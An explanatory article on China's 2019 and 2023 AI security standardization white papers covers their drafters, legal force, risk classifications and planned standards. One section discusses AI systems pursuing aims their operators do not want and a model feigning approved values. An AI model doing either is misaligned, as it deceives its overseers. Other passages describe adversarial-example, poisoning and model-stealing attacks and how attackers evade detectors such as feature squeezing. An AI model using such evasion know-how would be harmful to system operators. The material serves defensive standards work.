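# China's AI Security Standardization White Papers (2019 and 2023) and the standards they planned

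## Who wrote the white papers, and with what authority

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* is a Chinese planning document published in two editions, in October 2019 and May 2023. Both came out under the name of the Big Data Security Standards Special Working Group, part of TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Each edition surveys the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), reviews existing regulations and technical standards in China and other countries, and recommends which standards China should write next. A technical standard is an agreed set of requirements or test methods, such as rules for protecting the data in a face-recognition system. The first edition, TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), fills close to sixty pages in English translation. The second, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*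 by 姚, 上官 and colleagues (2023), has 23 pages, and its preface names the first as groundwork.

TC260's reason for writing the first edition goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the national AI strategy that the Chinese government issued in 2017. The plan called for, among other things, technical standards on cybersecurity and privacy protection in AI, and a system of AI security regulation and assessment. Two years later TC260 had standards for fingerprint and iris recognition and was working on smart homes and door locks, but the 2019 white paper conceded that there were "no officially established security standards for AI itself". TC260 had started a research project in 2018 to find out what such standards should cover, and much of the white paper comes from that project.

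The 2023 white paper does not mention the 2017 plan. It starts from generative AI and national security, and calls for standards that fill in the detail of three regulations: one on recommendation algorithms, one on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) and one on generative AI services, which was still a draft at the time. The 2019 white paper had also called for standards to support government supervision, but the Chinese regulations it could cite dealt with single sectors, such as drones, road tests of self-driving cars and finance.

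### The committee and the agencies behind it

TC260 dates from April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*, an entry in a database of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Formally, it is a technical committee of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which issues national standards. In practice, SAC, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) lead it jointly, according to SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardization.

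The CAC matters most here because it writes and enforces the rules for online services, including the three regulations that the 2023 drafters wanted to support, and because it supplies TC260's chair. The CAC is the public name of the office of a Communist Party commission. When TC260 formed its second committee in the mid-2010s, CAC vice minister Wang Xiujun became chair, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*. The seven vice-chairs came from the CAC, the MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the State Secrecy Bureau and three other bodies. Another CAC deputy head, Wang Jingtao, was chair in December 2024 and addressed the committee's plenary session in March 2026, according to the agenda from SESEC (2026).

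The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) houses TC260's secretariat, which does the committee's daily work, and a CESI vice president became secretary general of the second committee. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes CESI as a think tank under the MIIT, the industry ministry. The internet regulator chairs the committee while an institute of the industry ministry runs its office, which probably explains why CESI is listed first among the contributors to both white papers.

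TC260's big-data group wrote about AI, perhaps because the two subjects overlap in training data. TC260 created the group in 2016, and by October 2019 it had issued six national standards on data security and personal information. TC260 has since given AI its own working group, whose tasks include proposing a system of AI security standards, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. The white papers plan only security standards. Other committees handle other AI standards, such as one on management systems, and SAC set up a general working group in January 2018 to coordinate the whole field.

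TC260 has also changed its name, which can mislead anyone searching for it. Both white papers appeared while it was called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. It still had that name at its November 2023 meetings (SESEC, 2023), but SESEC (2024) attributes a notice of 19 February 2024 to "SAC/TC260 (Cybersecurity)". The name therefore changed in the winter of 2023–24. The full new name, National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, was in use by June (SESEC, *SAC/TC260 Cybersecurity Standard Week in 2024*, 2024), though some English texts kept the old one until at least December 2024.

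### Which documents bind anyone

Chinese standards bodies publish several kinds of text that look alike from a distance and differ a great deal in force.

| Document | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | A survey with recommendations | No one |
| Research project | A study of whether a standard is needed and what it should contain | No one |
| TC260 practice guide | Advice on how to apply existing laws and standards | No one |
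| TC260 technical document | A text from the committee itself, which may later become a national standard | No one by itself |
| GB/T standard | A recommended national standard | No one by itself |
| GB standard | A mandatory national standard | Everyone within its scope |

A recommended standard or a technical document is not binding by itself, but it can gain force when a regulator uses it to judge whether a company has complied with a rule or when a customer writes it into a contract. A practice guide is weaker. A recent one, on the ethics of AI applications, creates no new rules and mainly gathers existing law and common industry practice for smaller firms, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). TC260 adopted rules for drafting such guides in October 2024, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards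 practice guidelines* (2024) reports.

In December 2024, SESEC described a draft standard on labelling AI-generated content as China's first mandatory AI standard, so China had no mandatory AI standards when the white papers came out in 2019 and 2023.

The lists of standards at the back of the white papers include both finished standards and planned ones, which readers can usually tell apart by number. GB/T 41871-2022, on data in cars, is a published standard. An entry such as 20230253-T-469, on automated decisions that use personal information, is a project that SAC has approved but that is not yet finished. Between approval and publication, a standard goes through a draft, a version for public comment and a version for final approval. The 2023 list also includes standards from industry associations and from the Shanghai market regulator, which are not national standards.

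The two editions are white papers, so they belong in the top row of the table. The 2019 recommendations, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024) reprints in English, mostly begin with "we recommend", and the drafters cannot make the government do what they write it "should" do. Only a working group put its name to the white papers, whereas five central bodies, including SAC, the CAC and the MIIT, put their names to the Chinese government's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020).

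The white papers carry weight because people who drafted them also went on to write standards. Ren Kui of Zhejiang University and Hao Chunliang of CESI are both on the 2023 paper's author list. Both also spoke at TC260's meetings in December 2024, where SESEC introduced Ren as a drafter of the mandatory labelling standard and Hao reported on how China had applied its AI security standards. The white papers' recommendations are therefore a fair but not certain guide to what the committee will take up.

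### Companies among the drafters

The 2019 edition lists 29 institutions and 75 individual authors. Twenty-one of the institutions are companies, including the internet groups Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, the phone makers Huawei, OPPO and Vivo, the face-recognition firm Yitu, and at least five firms that sell security products (360, Topsec, Sangfor, Qi An Xin and NSFOCUS). IBM's Chinese subsidiary is the only foreign company. The other eight institutions are CESI, four universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two local public bodies.

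The 2023 edition names 20 institutions, 11 of them companies, and 42 people, a shorter and less commercial list than in 2019. The new institutions include SenseTime, another face-recognition firm, and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry. IBM China appears again. About half of the institutions had worked on the first edition, counting the branches of a group such as Tencent as one, and roughly ten individual names appear in both lists. Baidu and Huawei were third and fourth on the 2019 list, whereas CESI and four universities come before the first company in 2023. This order may or may not reflect who did the work.

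Most of these companies would have to work under the standards they were helping to plan. The argument for including them is mainly that they had knowledge the committee needed. In 2019 the people who had trained large models, labelled data for them and seen them attacked in use worked mostly in companies, and a committee without them could easily ask for tests that nobody can run. The 2019 white paper made a related proposal that selected pilot enterprises try out each standard and report whether it applied to their systems and was useful. TC260 had begun to give companies a larger role before it turned to AI. Its second committee grew from 48 members to 81, with a larger share of companies, and USITO noted that four foreign firms became full members for the first time.

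However, a company that helps decide which standards come first has an interest in the result. It can steer the committee towards requirements that it already meets or that its rivals will find expensive. Security vendors have a further motive, since new requirements create demand for their products. The 2019 white paper recommended AI procurement requirements in telecommunications, energy, transport, power and finance, and more support for standardization projects. Some of the institutions on its author list stood to gain from both. It also has an annex of nine case studies of AI security in practice, all from institutions on the author list, eight of them companies. The 2023 edition dropped the annex.

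It is hard to establish how far the companies shaped the plan to suit themselves, because apart from those case studies neither edition records who wrote which passage. Some of the content goes against their interests. The 2019 paper calls for the government to monitor AI at every stage from development to sale, and the 2023 paper, which SenseTime helped draft, gives compulsory face recognition at the gates of housing estates as an example of misuse. The CAC's control of the chair is also a kind of check on the companies, but it protects the regulator's interests and not necessarily the public's, and neither author list includes a consumer group.

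### Dates, translation and the word *anquan*

Sources give different dates for the first edition, most of which mark real steps in its publication. The cover date is October 2019. CESI put the text on its website on 1 November, and TC260 formally released it on 27 December, during one of its twice-yearly meeting weeks (SESEC, 2020). CSET's English translation followed on 14 May 2020. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, wrongly dates the chapter of recommendations to 1 November 2024, which is after it collected its own copy. Its label "not yet enacted" is also misleading, because white papers are not enacted.

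The second edition is dated May 2023, with no day given. Its drafters mention a European Parliament vote on 11 May, so they finished it later that month, about a month after the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI. No later edition seems to have appeared.

Two other Chinese documents have confusingly similar titles. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018), which had a new edition in 2021, covers AI standards of every kind. The *AI Security White Paper*, from the think tank CAICT, also deals with the use of AI for censorship and policing. DigiChina published parts of it in *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019).

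The word "security" in the English title of the TC260 paper is a translator's choice. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "security", which suggests protection against attackers, or "safety", which suggests freedom from accidents and harm. In a note to the 2019 edition, the translator says "security" is the better word for most of the text and uses it in doubtful cases as well.

The paper puts ethics, privacy and people's physical safety under the same heading as hacking, though an English reader can easily take it to be only about hacking. The English is also inconsistent. In one recommendation, the paper calls for a catalogue of highly dangerous "AI security risks" and, a few lines later, for standards to manage highly dangerous "AI safety" risks, as if these were separate subjects. The Chinese very likely has *anquan* in both places.

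Translating *anquan* as "safety" throughout would also have hidden two uses of the word that an English reader would not expect under "AI safety". It is the word in "national security", which the 2023 white paper invokes in its preface, and in "online ideological security", which the paper lists among the risks of AI.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the 2023 white paper had to add adjectives to distinguish the two English terms. Microsoft's principles for responsible AI pair reliability with safety and privacy with security. The paper translates "safety" there as "internal *anquan*" and "security" as "external *anquan*". It uses a different pair of adjectives for a British list that begins with safety and security.

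Later English titles also vary between "safety" and "security". TC260 calls its 2024 classification of AI risks the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in English, while SESEC (2025) calls it the AI Security Governance Framework. CSET preferred "security" in 2020 but chose "safety" for a later TC260 draft on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (SAMR and SAC). SESEC's *TC260 AI Standardization* (2025) begins with a note on how to understand TC260's use of "AI safety".

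## How the papers classify the risks of AI

Because *anquan* means both safety and security, Chapter 3 of TC260's 2019 paper covers risks ranging from stolen models to unemployment. It applies a definition from ordinary information security to all of them. A risk is the possibility that a threat uses a weakness in an AI asset to cause an incident or to affect the people concerned. The assets are data, algorithm models, infrastructure, products and services, and the industries that use them. The chapter follows the order of this definition, covering attacks, then weaknesses (which it calls "hidden dangers") and consequences, and ends with the properties that a secure AI system should have.

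### Attacks, weaknesses and consequences in 2019

An AI system is vulnerable to the same attacks as any other computer system, such as a flood of requests that knocks a server offline. The 2019 paper adds four kinds of attack that are specific to AI, and mostly to machine learning.

| Attack | How it works | Stage it strikes | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | The attacker alters an input slightly, and the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence | Training, testing and use | Integrity and usability of the model |
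| Data poisoning | The attacker slips crafted bad data into the training set | Training | Integrity of the data, availability of the model |
| Model stealing | The attacker queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers, or works back to its parameters and training data | Use | Confidentiality of model and data, privacy |
| Attacks on the surrounding system | The attacker hijacks the running program or fakes a hardware device | Training or use, to judge by the drafters' examples | Confidentiality of data, integrity of data and calculations |

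Poisoning requires access to the training data, so it works best against systems that keep learning from new data, such as recommendation systems and spam filters. An attacker can use adversarial examples to impersonate someone to a face-recognition system, or to get spam and malicious PDF files past a filter. The drafters list training among the stages for adversarial examples, which is odd because they call corrupting the training data poisoning.

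The weaknesses fall into five groups. Algorithm models can be fragile, biased or impossible to explain. The data and privacy group is the longest because it covers data from collection to storage and sharing. A self-driving car, for instance, records much of its surroundings to find pedestrians. People can hardly withdraw their data once a company has trained a model on it. In February 2019 the firm SenseNets exposed face-recognition records of more than 2.5 million people, mainly because it had left a database without a password. The infrastructure group covers flaws in open-source software such as TensorFlow and Caffe, in which Chinese security firms had repeatedly found vulnerabilities. Applications have all of these problems and add their own. For example, an attacker can take the chip out of a smart speaker and plant a back door in it.

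The last group of risks is the abuse of AI. In 2017, criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere used synthetic speech to pose as their victims' relatives. In 2018, a team at Northwest University built a program, tuned on only 500 examples, that solved login verification codes within 0.05 seconds.

The chapter then describes consequences for national security, social ethics and personal safety. The national security risks are new weapons, the steering of public opinion, and the leakage of state secrets through AI-assisted intelligence work. The social ethics risks are unemployment and inequality, companion robots so obliging that people need each other less, and uncertainty over who is liable when an AI system misdiagnoses a patient. The personal safety risks are faulty or hacked cars and medical devices, and autonomous weapons, including "killer bees" that use face recognition to pick out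 targets.

Some of these entries do not fit the chapter's opening definition of risk. A fraudster who uses a speech synthesiser is not exploiting a weakness in it, because it works as its makers intended. AI can cause unemployment without an attacker or a fault, and may cause more of it when it works well. The definition fits the first half of the chapter well, but the second half is closer to a list of concerns people had in 2019.

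### Eight attributes and a definition

The 2019 white paper sets eight security attributes to counter these dangers. The first three are standard in cybersecurity, and the other five address problems that AI makes worse. Yao (姚) and colleagues revised the list in 2023.

| Attribute in 2019 | Meaning | In the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Models and data do not leak to unauthorised people | Kept |
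| Integrity | Nobody tampers with, replaces or forges any part of the system | Kept |
| Availability | The system works when people need it and recovers quickly after an incident | Kept |
| Controllability | People can prevent abuse of the system, test it and predict its behaviour | No longer a separate attribute |
| Robustness | Performance holds up under interference, abnormal inputs or harsh conditions | Part of a wider "reliability" |
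| Transparency | Users can see how the system works and trace its decisions | Split into transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Representative data and diverse design teams prevent biased results | Kept, as equal treatment of people and groups |
| Privacy | Personal information has the protection of rules such as consent and minimum use | Kept, and extended to trade secrets |

The 2019 chapter ends by defining AI security. It says AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity" and adapts its definition from China's Cybersecurity Law: taking the measures needed to prevent attacks, intrusions, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents, and to keep an AI system running stably and reliably. The system must also respect the principles that it should serve people and that its designers and operators should answer for its results.

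The definition ends with the attributes that these measures should guarantee, but it lists only seven of the eight, omitting controllability without explanation. This was probably a slip, since the drafters had prescribed controllability as the remedy for abuse a page earlier. It is still unfortunate, because controllability is the attribute that deals most directly with whether people can control a system.

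### A doctored road sign

One of the paper's examples illustrates each part of the scheme. In an adversarial-example attack, someone alters a road sign so that the model in a self-driving car misreads it. The weakness is in the algorithm model, whose output changes when the image changes slightly. The car reads the sign as a speed limit and drives on, perhaps into other traffic, so the harm is to personal safety. The attribute the model lacked is robustness. The drafters also count such attacks as damage to a model's integrity, even though the attacker does not alter the model, so attacks and attributes do not correspond exactly.

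The English translation calls the altered sign a "parking sign", very likely because the translator chose the wrong meaning of 停车, which can mean either "stop" or "park". An altered parking sign makes little sense as a danger, and 冀 uses 停车 for a stop sign in *人工智能安全*, lecture slides from Zhejiang University. The example comes from a study by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which put black and white stickers on a real Stop sign. The model classified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* describes the same experiment with a "no passage" sign.

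The white paper also overstates what the study found. It refers to a real-time object detection system, which has to find the sign in a street scene before labelling it. In that study, Eykholt and colleagues attacked only classifiers, which label a picture already cropped to the sign.

Researchers later tested attacks on production cars, with mixed results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected, probably in part because many commercial systems store signs in memory by location. The attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) made production vehicles display a false speed limit or "Children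 Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The team drove past each sign only ten times and cleared the car's memory between runs, but the drafters' concern is now supported by tests on production cars as well as on laboratory models.

The 2019 paper cites the same study for a second claim, that more accurate models are generally less robust and that robustness has a linear relationship with the logarithm of the error rate. This almost certainly comes from Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, who compared 18 image classifiers. For each one they measured the smallest change to an image that would fool it. Among the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, they found that

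distortion = a + b × log(classification error),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data and b is positive. The fewer mistakes a model makes on ordinary images, the smaller the change that fools it. On one of their fitted lines, the most accurate model, NASNet, gives way to less than a third of the change that the much older AlexNet withstands.

Su and colleagues also describe the stop-sign attack in nearly the same words as the white paper, including the "real-time" system, and the stop-sign study is number 12 in both reference lists. The drafters probably took both points from Su and colleagues and attached the wrong reference to one of them. The trade-off exists, but its size can change. In experiments for *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), each doubling of the training data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%. Certified robust accuracy is the share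 of images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no change below a set size can alter the answer.

### How AdvBox detects an attack

The annex of case studies in the 2019 paper describes a defence, Baidu's AdvBox. AdvBox is a set of tools for attacking models, hardening them and detecting adversarial examples. The detector relies on the fact that a small change rarely matters to an honest picture. It works as follows:

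1. The model f classifies the input x.
2. AdvBox transforms the input in two ways, T₁ and T₂, and the model classifies both results.
3. A function D measures how far each new prediction is from the original one, which gives d₁ and d₂.
4. If the larger of d₁ and d₂ exceeds a threshold ε, AdvBox flags the input as adversarial.

Baidu's annex does not specify the transformations, but the method closely resembles *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which simplifies an image and compares the model's predictions before and after. Smoothing an image of a stop sign, for example, leaves the sign recognisable but may disrupt a fragile pattern that pushes the model towards "speed limit". The *Advbox* toolbox (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) includes feature squeezing among its six defences.

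The method works much less well against an attacker who knows about it. Feature squeezing distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones with up to 99.74% accuracy in its inventors' tests. But in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), researchers built images that the model misclassified in the same way before and after squeezing, so the two predictions agreed and the detector did not flag them. Road-sign stickers may also be hard to detect, since their designers optimise them to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions in its guidance on such attacks that no foolproof defence exists yet.

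### The six risks of 2023

The 2023 paper replaces this structure with a three-page list of six risks and does not treat attacks and consequences separately.

The first risk is that AI companies train on what their users type, and the data may leak. 姚 and colleagues point out that people let down their guard when talking to a chatbot, and that employees paste in trade secrets to get answers. The second is that models had become harder to explain as they grew. Researchers had started to use AI to explain large models, but there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was explainable. The third is unreliability. Developers cannot list every abnormal situation in advance, and the drafters blame this for the slow spread of self-driving cars and fully automatic surgery. The fourth is misuse, which includes fraud with fake video and apps that feed people more of the same content. The fifth is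 theft of models and processed training data, which have become companies' core assets.

The sixth risk, to "network ideological security", has no real counterpart in the 2019 paper. According to the 2023 paper, a chatbot that only computes the statistically best answer may seem less human, so developers add answers they consider right and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving similar ones. But political and moral questions often have no answer that the whole world accepts, so a model that suits one society may conflict with the views of another. The paper concludes that if people in China use a model whose built-in views go against Chinese social consensus and accepted morals, this may damage the country's online ideological security.

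Most of the argument is sound. Developers do shape a model's opinions in training, and the paper describes elsewhere how American companies build their country's laws and mainstream values into products through selected training data, content filters and hidden instructions. The last step is weaker, because the paper names no model that has had this effect and offers no evidence that users change their views. It also does not explain who determines the social consensus on a question that divides people in China. A Chinese developer's values could also differ from those of its users, but the paper treats the problem only as a difference between countries.

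A similar idea soon appeared in Chinese diplomacy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) of October 2023 asks those who supply AI to other countries to obey local law. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion or interfere with another country's social system. The 2019 white paper had already warned that someone could use AI to sway the public. By 2023 the concern had widened to include models that might spread unwelcome ideas even if nobody meant any harm.

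The 2023 paper drops much of the 2019 chapter. It does not mention unemployment, companion robots, legal liability or data poisoning, and it mentions weapons only when summarizing Google's promise not to build them. It no longer treats bias as a separate risk, although it still lists fairness as an attribute. The cuts to weapons and unemployment are easy to defend, because a cybersecurity committee can do little about either. The omission of data poisoning is harder to explain, because it is the kind of technical attack that such a committee deals with.

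### Systems that act against their operators' wishes

Both classifications work well for attacks and data leaks. They are much less useful for the risk that a capable system pursues something its operators do not want, because there may be no attacker and the system may be running stably and reliably.

The 2019 paper comes closest to discussing loss of human control over AI in a passage on unpredictable behaviour. It says that if a system goes on learning after its release, its behaviour may depend mainly on what it learns without supervision, and people may find it hard to predict. The paper lists this under infrastructure, next to software flaws, and doesn't discuss it further. It treats controllability mostly as a matter of stopping people from abusing AI, and its definition of AI security covers accidents without mentioning a system's own aims. The drafters knew of the concern about control,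 since the paper's survey of ethical principles includes human control and "non-subversion" from the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference on beneficial AI. But they considered general AI to be "still in its infancy" and the AI of the day to be lacking in autonomy.

The view of general AI had changed by 2023. 姚 and colleagues write that large models had developed abilities close to those of humans, for reasons nobody yet understood, and that this led people to believe general AI might be coming. They expect general systems to become the base of a new AI "ecosystem", with specialised ones around it. They describe value alignment, the attempt to make a model's behaviour fit human values, as training in which people write and rank answers. However, they do not treat any of this as a problem of control in their chapter on risk. There they mention this kind of training only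 to warn that it may instil the wrong society's values, and do not consider that the training might fail, or that a model might learn to give approved answers without acting on the values behind them.

In 2019, it was reasonable for a standards plan to deal with systems already in use, since a committee cannot write a test method for a machine that does not exist. The 2019 recommendations, in AGORA's copy, put urgent needs first and base the work on security incidents. Companies were already selling face recognition and smart speakers with faults that a standard could address.

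That explanation is less convincing for 2023. Naming a risk is much easier than writing a standard for it, and the 2019 white paper had already named autonomous weapons and proposed early warning of highly dangerous AI. Other Chinese institutions were also raising the subject. Six months after the second white paper, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), a report on governing large models, listed the difficulty of controlling AI's "autonomous evolution" among the problems regulators faced. TC260's own AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2024.

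## The standards the papers planned

In October 2019 TC260 had security standards for personal data and for several products that use AI, but none for AI itself. Its project on smart door locks was to cover Tesla coils, whose electromagnetic pulses can open some electronic locks. Its vehicle projects covered on-board electronics, and TC260 acknowledged in its 2019 white paper that, strictly speaking, they were not standards for self-driving. A company that trained an image classifier could therefore find Chinese rules for protecting people's photographs, but no national standard for judging how easily an attacker could fool the classifier.

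The drafters did not have to start from nothing. They list an industry association's specification from 2018, T/CESA 1026-2018, for assessing the reliability of deep learning algorithms from the first requirements through to operation. They also drew on international work, chiefly that of SC 42, a subcommittee on AI that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC decided to set up in October 2017. By 2019 its working group on trustworthiness was preparing documents on four subjects that matter here:

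- bias, which NIST had proposed
- trustworthiness in general, including transparency, verifiability and controllability
- the robustness of neural networks, a French proposal that covers several ways of checking a network
- risk management

The Chinese plan has a heading for model trustworthiness, and robustness is one of the requirements under it. The drafters cite SC 42's work when they recommend starting with requirements for algorithm models, and add that these should suit how AI is applied in China. The IEEE, an engineers' association, had more than a dozen standards on AI ethics in progress, but they influenced the plan much less.

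### Six parts and a road sign

The drafters sorted the standards they thought China needed into six parts.

| Part | What its standards would regulate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Terms, a reference architecture and basic security requirements | An agreed definition of robustness |
| Data, algorithms and models | Security of data sets, privacy, and trustworthiness of models | How a model should recover from extreme conditions |
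| Technology and systems | Open-source frameworks, system engineering, chips and servers, and protective techniques | Detection of swapped faces in video |
| Management and services | Risk management, supply chains, daily operation and the competence of service providers | Emergency response once a service is running |
| Testing and evaluation | Tests of algorithms, systems and applications, and the indicators they use | Whether an algorithm meets its security requirements |
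| Products and applications | Particular products, such as smart speakers, door locks and self-driving cars | Security of an automated customer-service agent |

The new standards also had to fit with China's existing standards for cloud computing, big data and personal information. For instance, privacy standards for AI were to focus on problems common to AI, such as attackers using a trained model to recover the personal data it was trained on.

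Several of the planned standards would apply to the doctored road sign. One on model trustworthiness could require the car's classifier to keep reading the sign correctly despite the stickers. Another on security techniques would cover defences, since the drafters list resistance to adversarial examples under it. An evaluation standard would set out how to test the classifier, and a standard for self-driving cars would apply all these requirements to the vehicle.

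These standards depend on one another. A laboratory cannot pass or fail a classifier until someone decides how large an alteration it must withstand, and the white paper gives no figures. Baidu's case study in the annex describes one possible measure, a lower bound on the change needed to fool a model, which its AdvBox tools search for. But a sticker can cover a large part of a sign and still leave it legible to a driver, so a limit on the size of the change would not be enough to define what a car should withstand. The case study also describes a system that switches the model off and uses a fallback in extreme conditions.

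### Seven standards to write first

The drafters gave priority to seven standards. They supplied only titles, but their account of the six parts shows roughly what most of them would contain:

- **Security reference framework:** the roles and components of an AI system and the relationships between them.
- **Dataset security:** the protection and quality of data from collection onwards.
- **Data labelling security:** the work of the people who tag training data. Most companies outsourced some of it to save money, and labellers who see the raw data can steal or corrupt it.
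- **Machine learning model trustworthiness:** robustness, explainability, bias and recovery from failure.
- **Open-source framework security:** the shared software on which developers build models, such as TensorFlow.
- **Application security guide:** probably practical advice for organisations that develop, run or use AI. TC260 had begun a research project on this in 2019.
- **Security service capability requirements:** the technical and managerial competence of companies that sell AI services.

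The drafters chose standards on the principle of "emergency use first, driven by safety incidents", in CSET's translation. They give priority to standards where the security need is pressing and the technology is already mature. For applications, they also consider how widely used and how sensitive the application is. They do not link each standard to an incident, but some links are easy to see. The SenseNets leak is a reason for standards on data sets, and the flaws that Chinese security firms kept finding in TensorFlow and Caffe are a reason for standards on frameworks.

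This is a sensible rule for a committee with limited time, because an incident shows that a danger is real and gives the drafters something definite to prevent. But the rule favours products already in use over systems that might do more harm later, and a committee that waits for incidents will always be too late to prevent the first one. That delay matters little when a door lock fails, but a good deal when the failure would be hard to reverse.

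The white paper also gives priority to a large part of the standards system. None of the seven titles is a testing standard, but elsewhere the white paper prioritizes tests of robustness, privacy protection and data sets. It also prioritizes smart door locks, smart speakers and automated customer service, and calls for standards for smart products to come before those for applications.

China's national government took up much of the plan within a year. Its July 2020 guidelines for all AI standards divide security into the same six parts and include all seven priorities under the same or similar names. The wording is so close that the drafters very likely worked from the white paper.

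### Early warning and supervision

The 2019 white paper ends with seven recommendations, which AGORA reprints:

1. Plan the whole system of standards, and turn ethical principles, especially those against algorithmic discrimination, into requirements.
2. Speed up work in key areas, beginning with the seven standards.
3. Try standards out in pilot enterprises and promote their use.
4. Train specialists in AI security and in writing standards.
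5. Take part in international work, with more Chinese experts as editors of international standards.
6. Set up early warning for highly dangerous AI risks "as soon as possible".
7. Use standards to support government supervision of AI.

The first five are mostly about producing good standards and getting people to use them. The last two would also require the government to set up new mechanisms.

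The white paper proposed three steps for early warning. The first was to review AI technologies, products and applications that could cause high-impact security problems, and sort them into a catalogue. The second was to draw up a warning plan suited to the characteristics of each. The third was to write standards for identifying, analysing and dealing with the risks. According to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), China's 2017 AI plan had already called for monitoring and early-warning mechanisms. The white paper added the catalogue and the standards for managing the items in it.

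This recommendation partly makes up for the weakness of a rule driven by incidents, because a warning is only useful if it comes before the harm. However, the drafters did not name an agency to keep the catalogue, suggest any entries for it, set a threshold for "highly dangerous", or explain what a developer would have to do after a warning. Without these details, the catalogue could easily be ignored.

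The wider proposal on supervision would have the government use standards as the starting point for a monitoring system that follows AI through design, development, data collection and sale. The aim is to stop people from using AI illegally or outside its intended purpose. This too has a precedent in the 2017 plan, which called for oversight from algorithm design to application. A further proposal would set procurement requirements for AI supply chains, so that government departments and key industries could manage the risks in what they buy.

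Standards are useful to a supervisor because laws rarely go into technical detail. An inspector who wants to check how a company collected its training data needs a description of acceptable practice, and the company needs to know in advance what the inspector will look for. But technical standards are much better for judging whether a system works securely than whether someone should be using it. A face-recognition system could pass every test of accuracy and data protection at both an airport and the gate of a housing estate, yet using it at the housing estate might still be an abuse. The proposal also assumes that a system has an intended purpose against which its use can be judged. That was reasonable for the smart speakers and door locks of 2019, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

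### What changed in 2023

The 2023 white paper is shorter and closer to the regulator's immediate work. 姚 and colleagues name five needs:

- **Definitions and measures of the security attributes.** International documents had begun to agree on terms such as reliability, explainability and fairness, but their definitions still differed.
- **Protection of what users type in.** This can include identity numbers, home addresses, details of a person's health or emotional life, trade secrets and even state secrets.
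- **Guidance on defending AI services against attack.** The threats include model stealing and "hill climbing", in which an attacker alters an input little by little and keeps each change that brings the system closer to accepting it.
- **Security assessment.** A product or service should show a basic level of security before a company offers it.
- **Standards for generative AI,** especially on training data and human annotation.

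The 2023 white paper makes three recommendations, down from seven in 2019: improve the system of standards, study the foundations, and speed up the standards that industry urgently needs. The first recommendation lists only five areas of work, because data, algorithms and models no longer form a separate area. They may have been moved into the foundations, which include a standard on machine learning algorithms. The paper makes no recommendation on training specialists, taking part in international work or early warning. The omission of early warning is the hardest to understand, since the paper predicts that general AI will become the base on which other applications depend.

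The 2019 white paper supported supervision in general terms by proposing a monitoring system. The 2023 white paper is more specific and calls for four standards to support the CAC's three regulations. It names the regulations as a group and does not match each draft standard to one, but most of the matches are clear.

SESEC pairs two of the drafts, on training data and on human annotation, with Articles 7 and 8 of the CAC's final rules for generative AI. Article 7 requires, among other things, lawful sources of data, and Article 8 requires clear and specific rules for annotators. Since annotators may also rank a model's answers, the annotation draft may be relevant to the paper's concern about online ideological security, although the paper does not make this connection.

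The third draft and the November 2022 regulation both cover deep synthesis. The regulation's requirements include labeling synthetic media and assessing security, according to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

The fourth draft, on automated decisions that use personal information, corresponds less closely to any of the three regulations. The nearest is the one on recommendation algorithms, since choosing what to show someone based on their data is an automated decision. But Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2023) reports that the draft TC260 released for comment in August 2023 applied to anyone who handles personal information and makes automated decisions with it. That would include decisions unrelated to recommendations.

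None of the four standards is mainly about what users type into a chatbot, even though that is the first risk the paper lists. 姚 and colleagues recommend only preliminary research on it. They probably chose the four partly because a regulation needed them.

The annex shows how far China still had to go. It lists four standards on AI security proper:

| Standard | Responsible body | Stage in May 2023 |
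|---|---|---|
| Security assessment of machine learning algorithms | TC260 | Awaiting final approval |
| Security framework for AI computing platforms | TC260 | Out for comment |
| AI management systems | The AI subcommittee of the national IT standards committee | Project approved |
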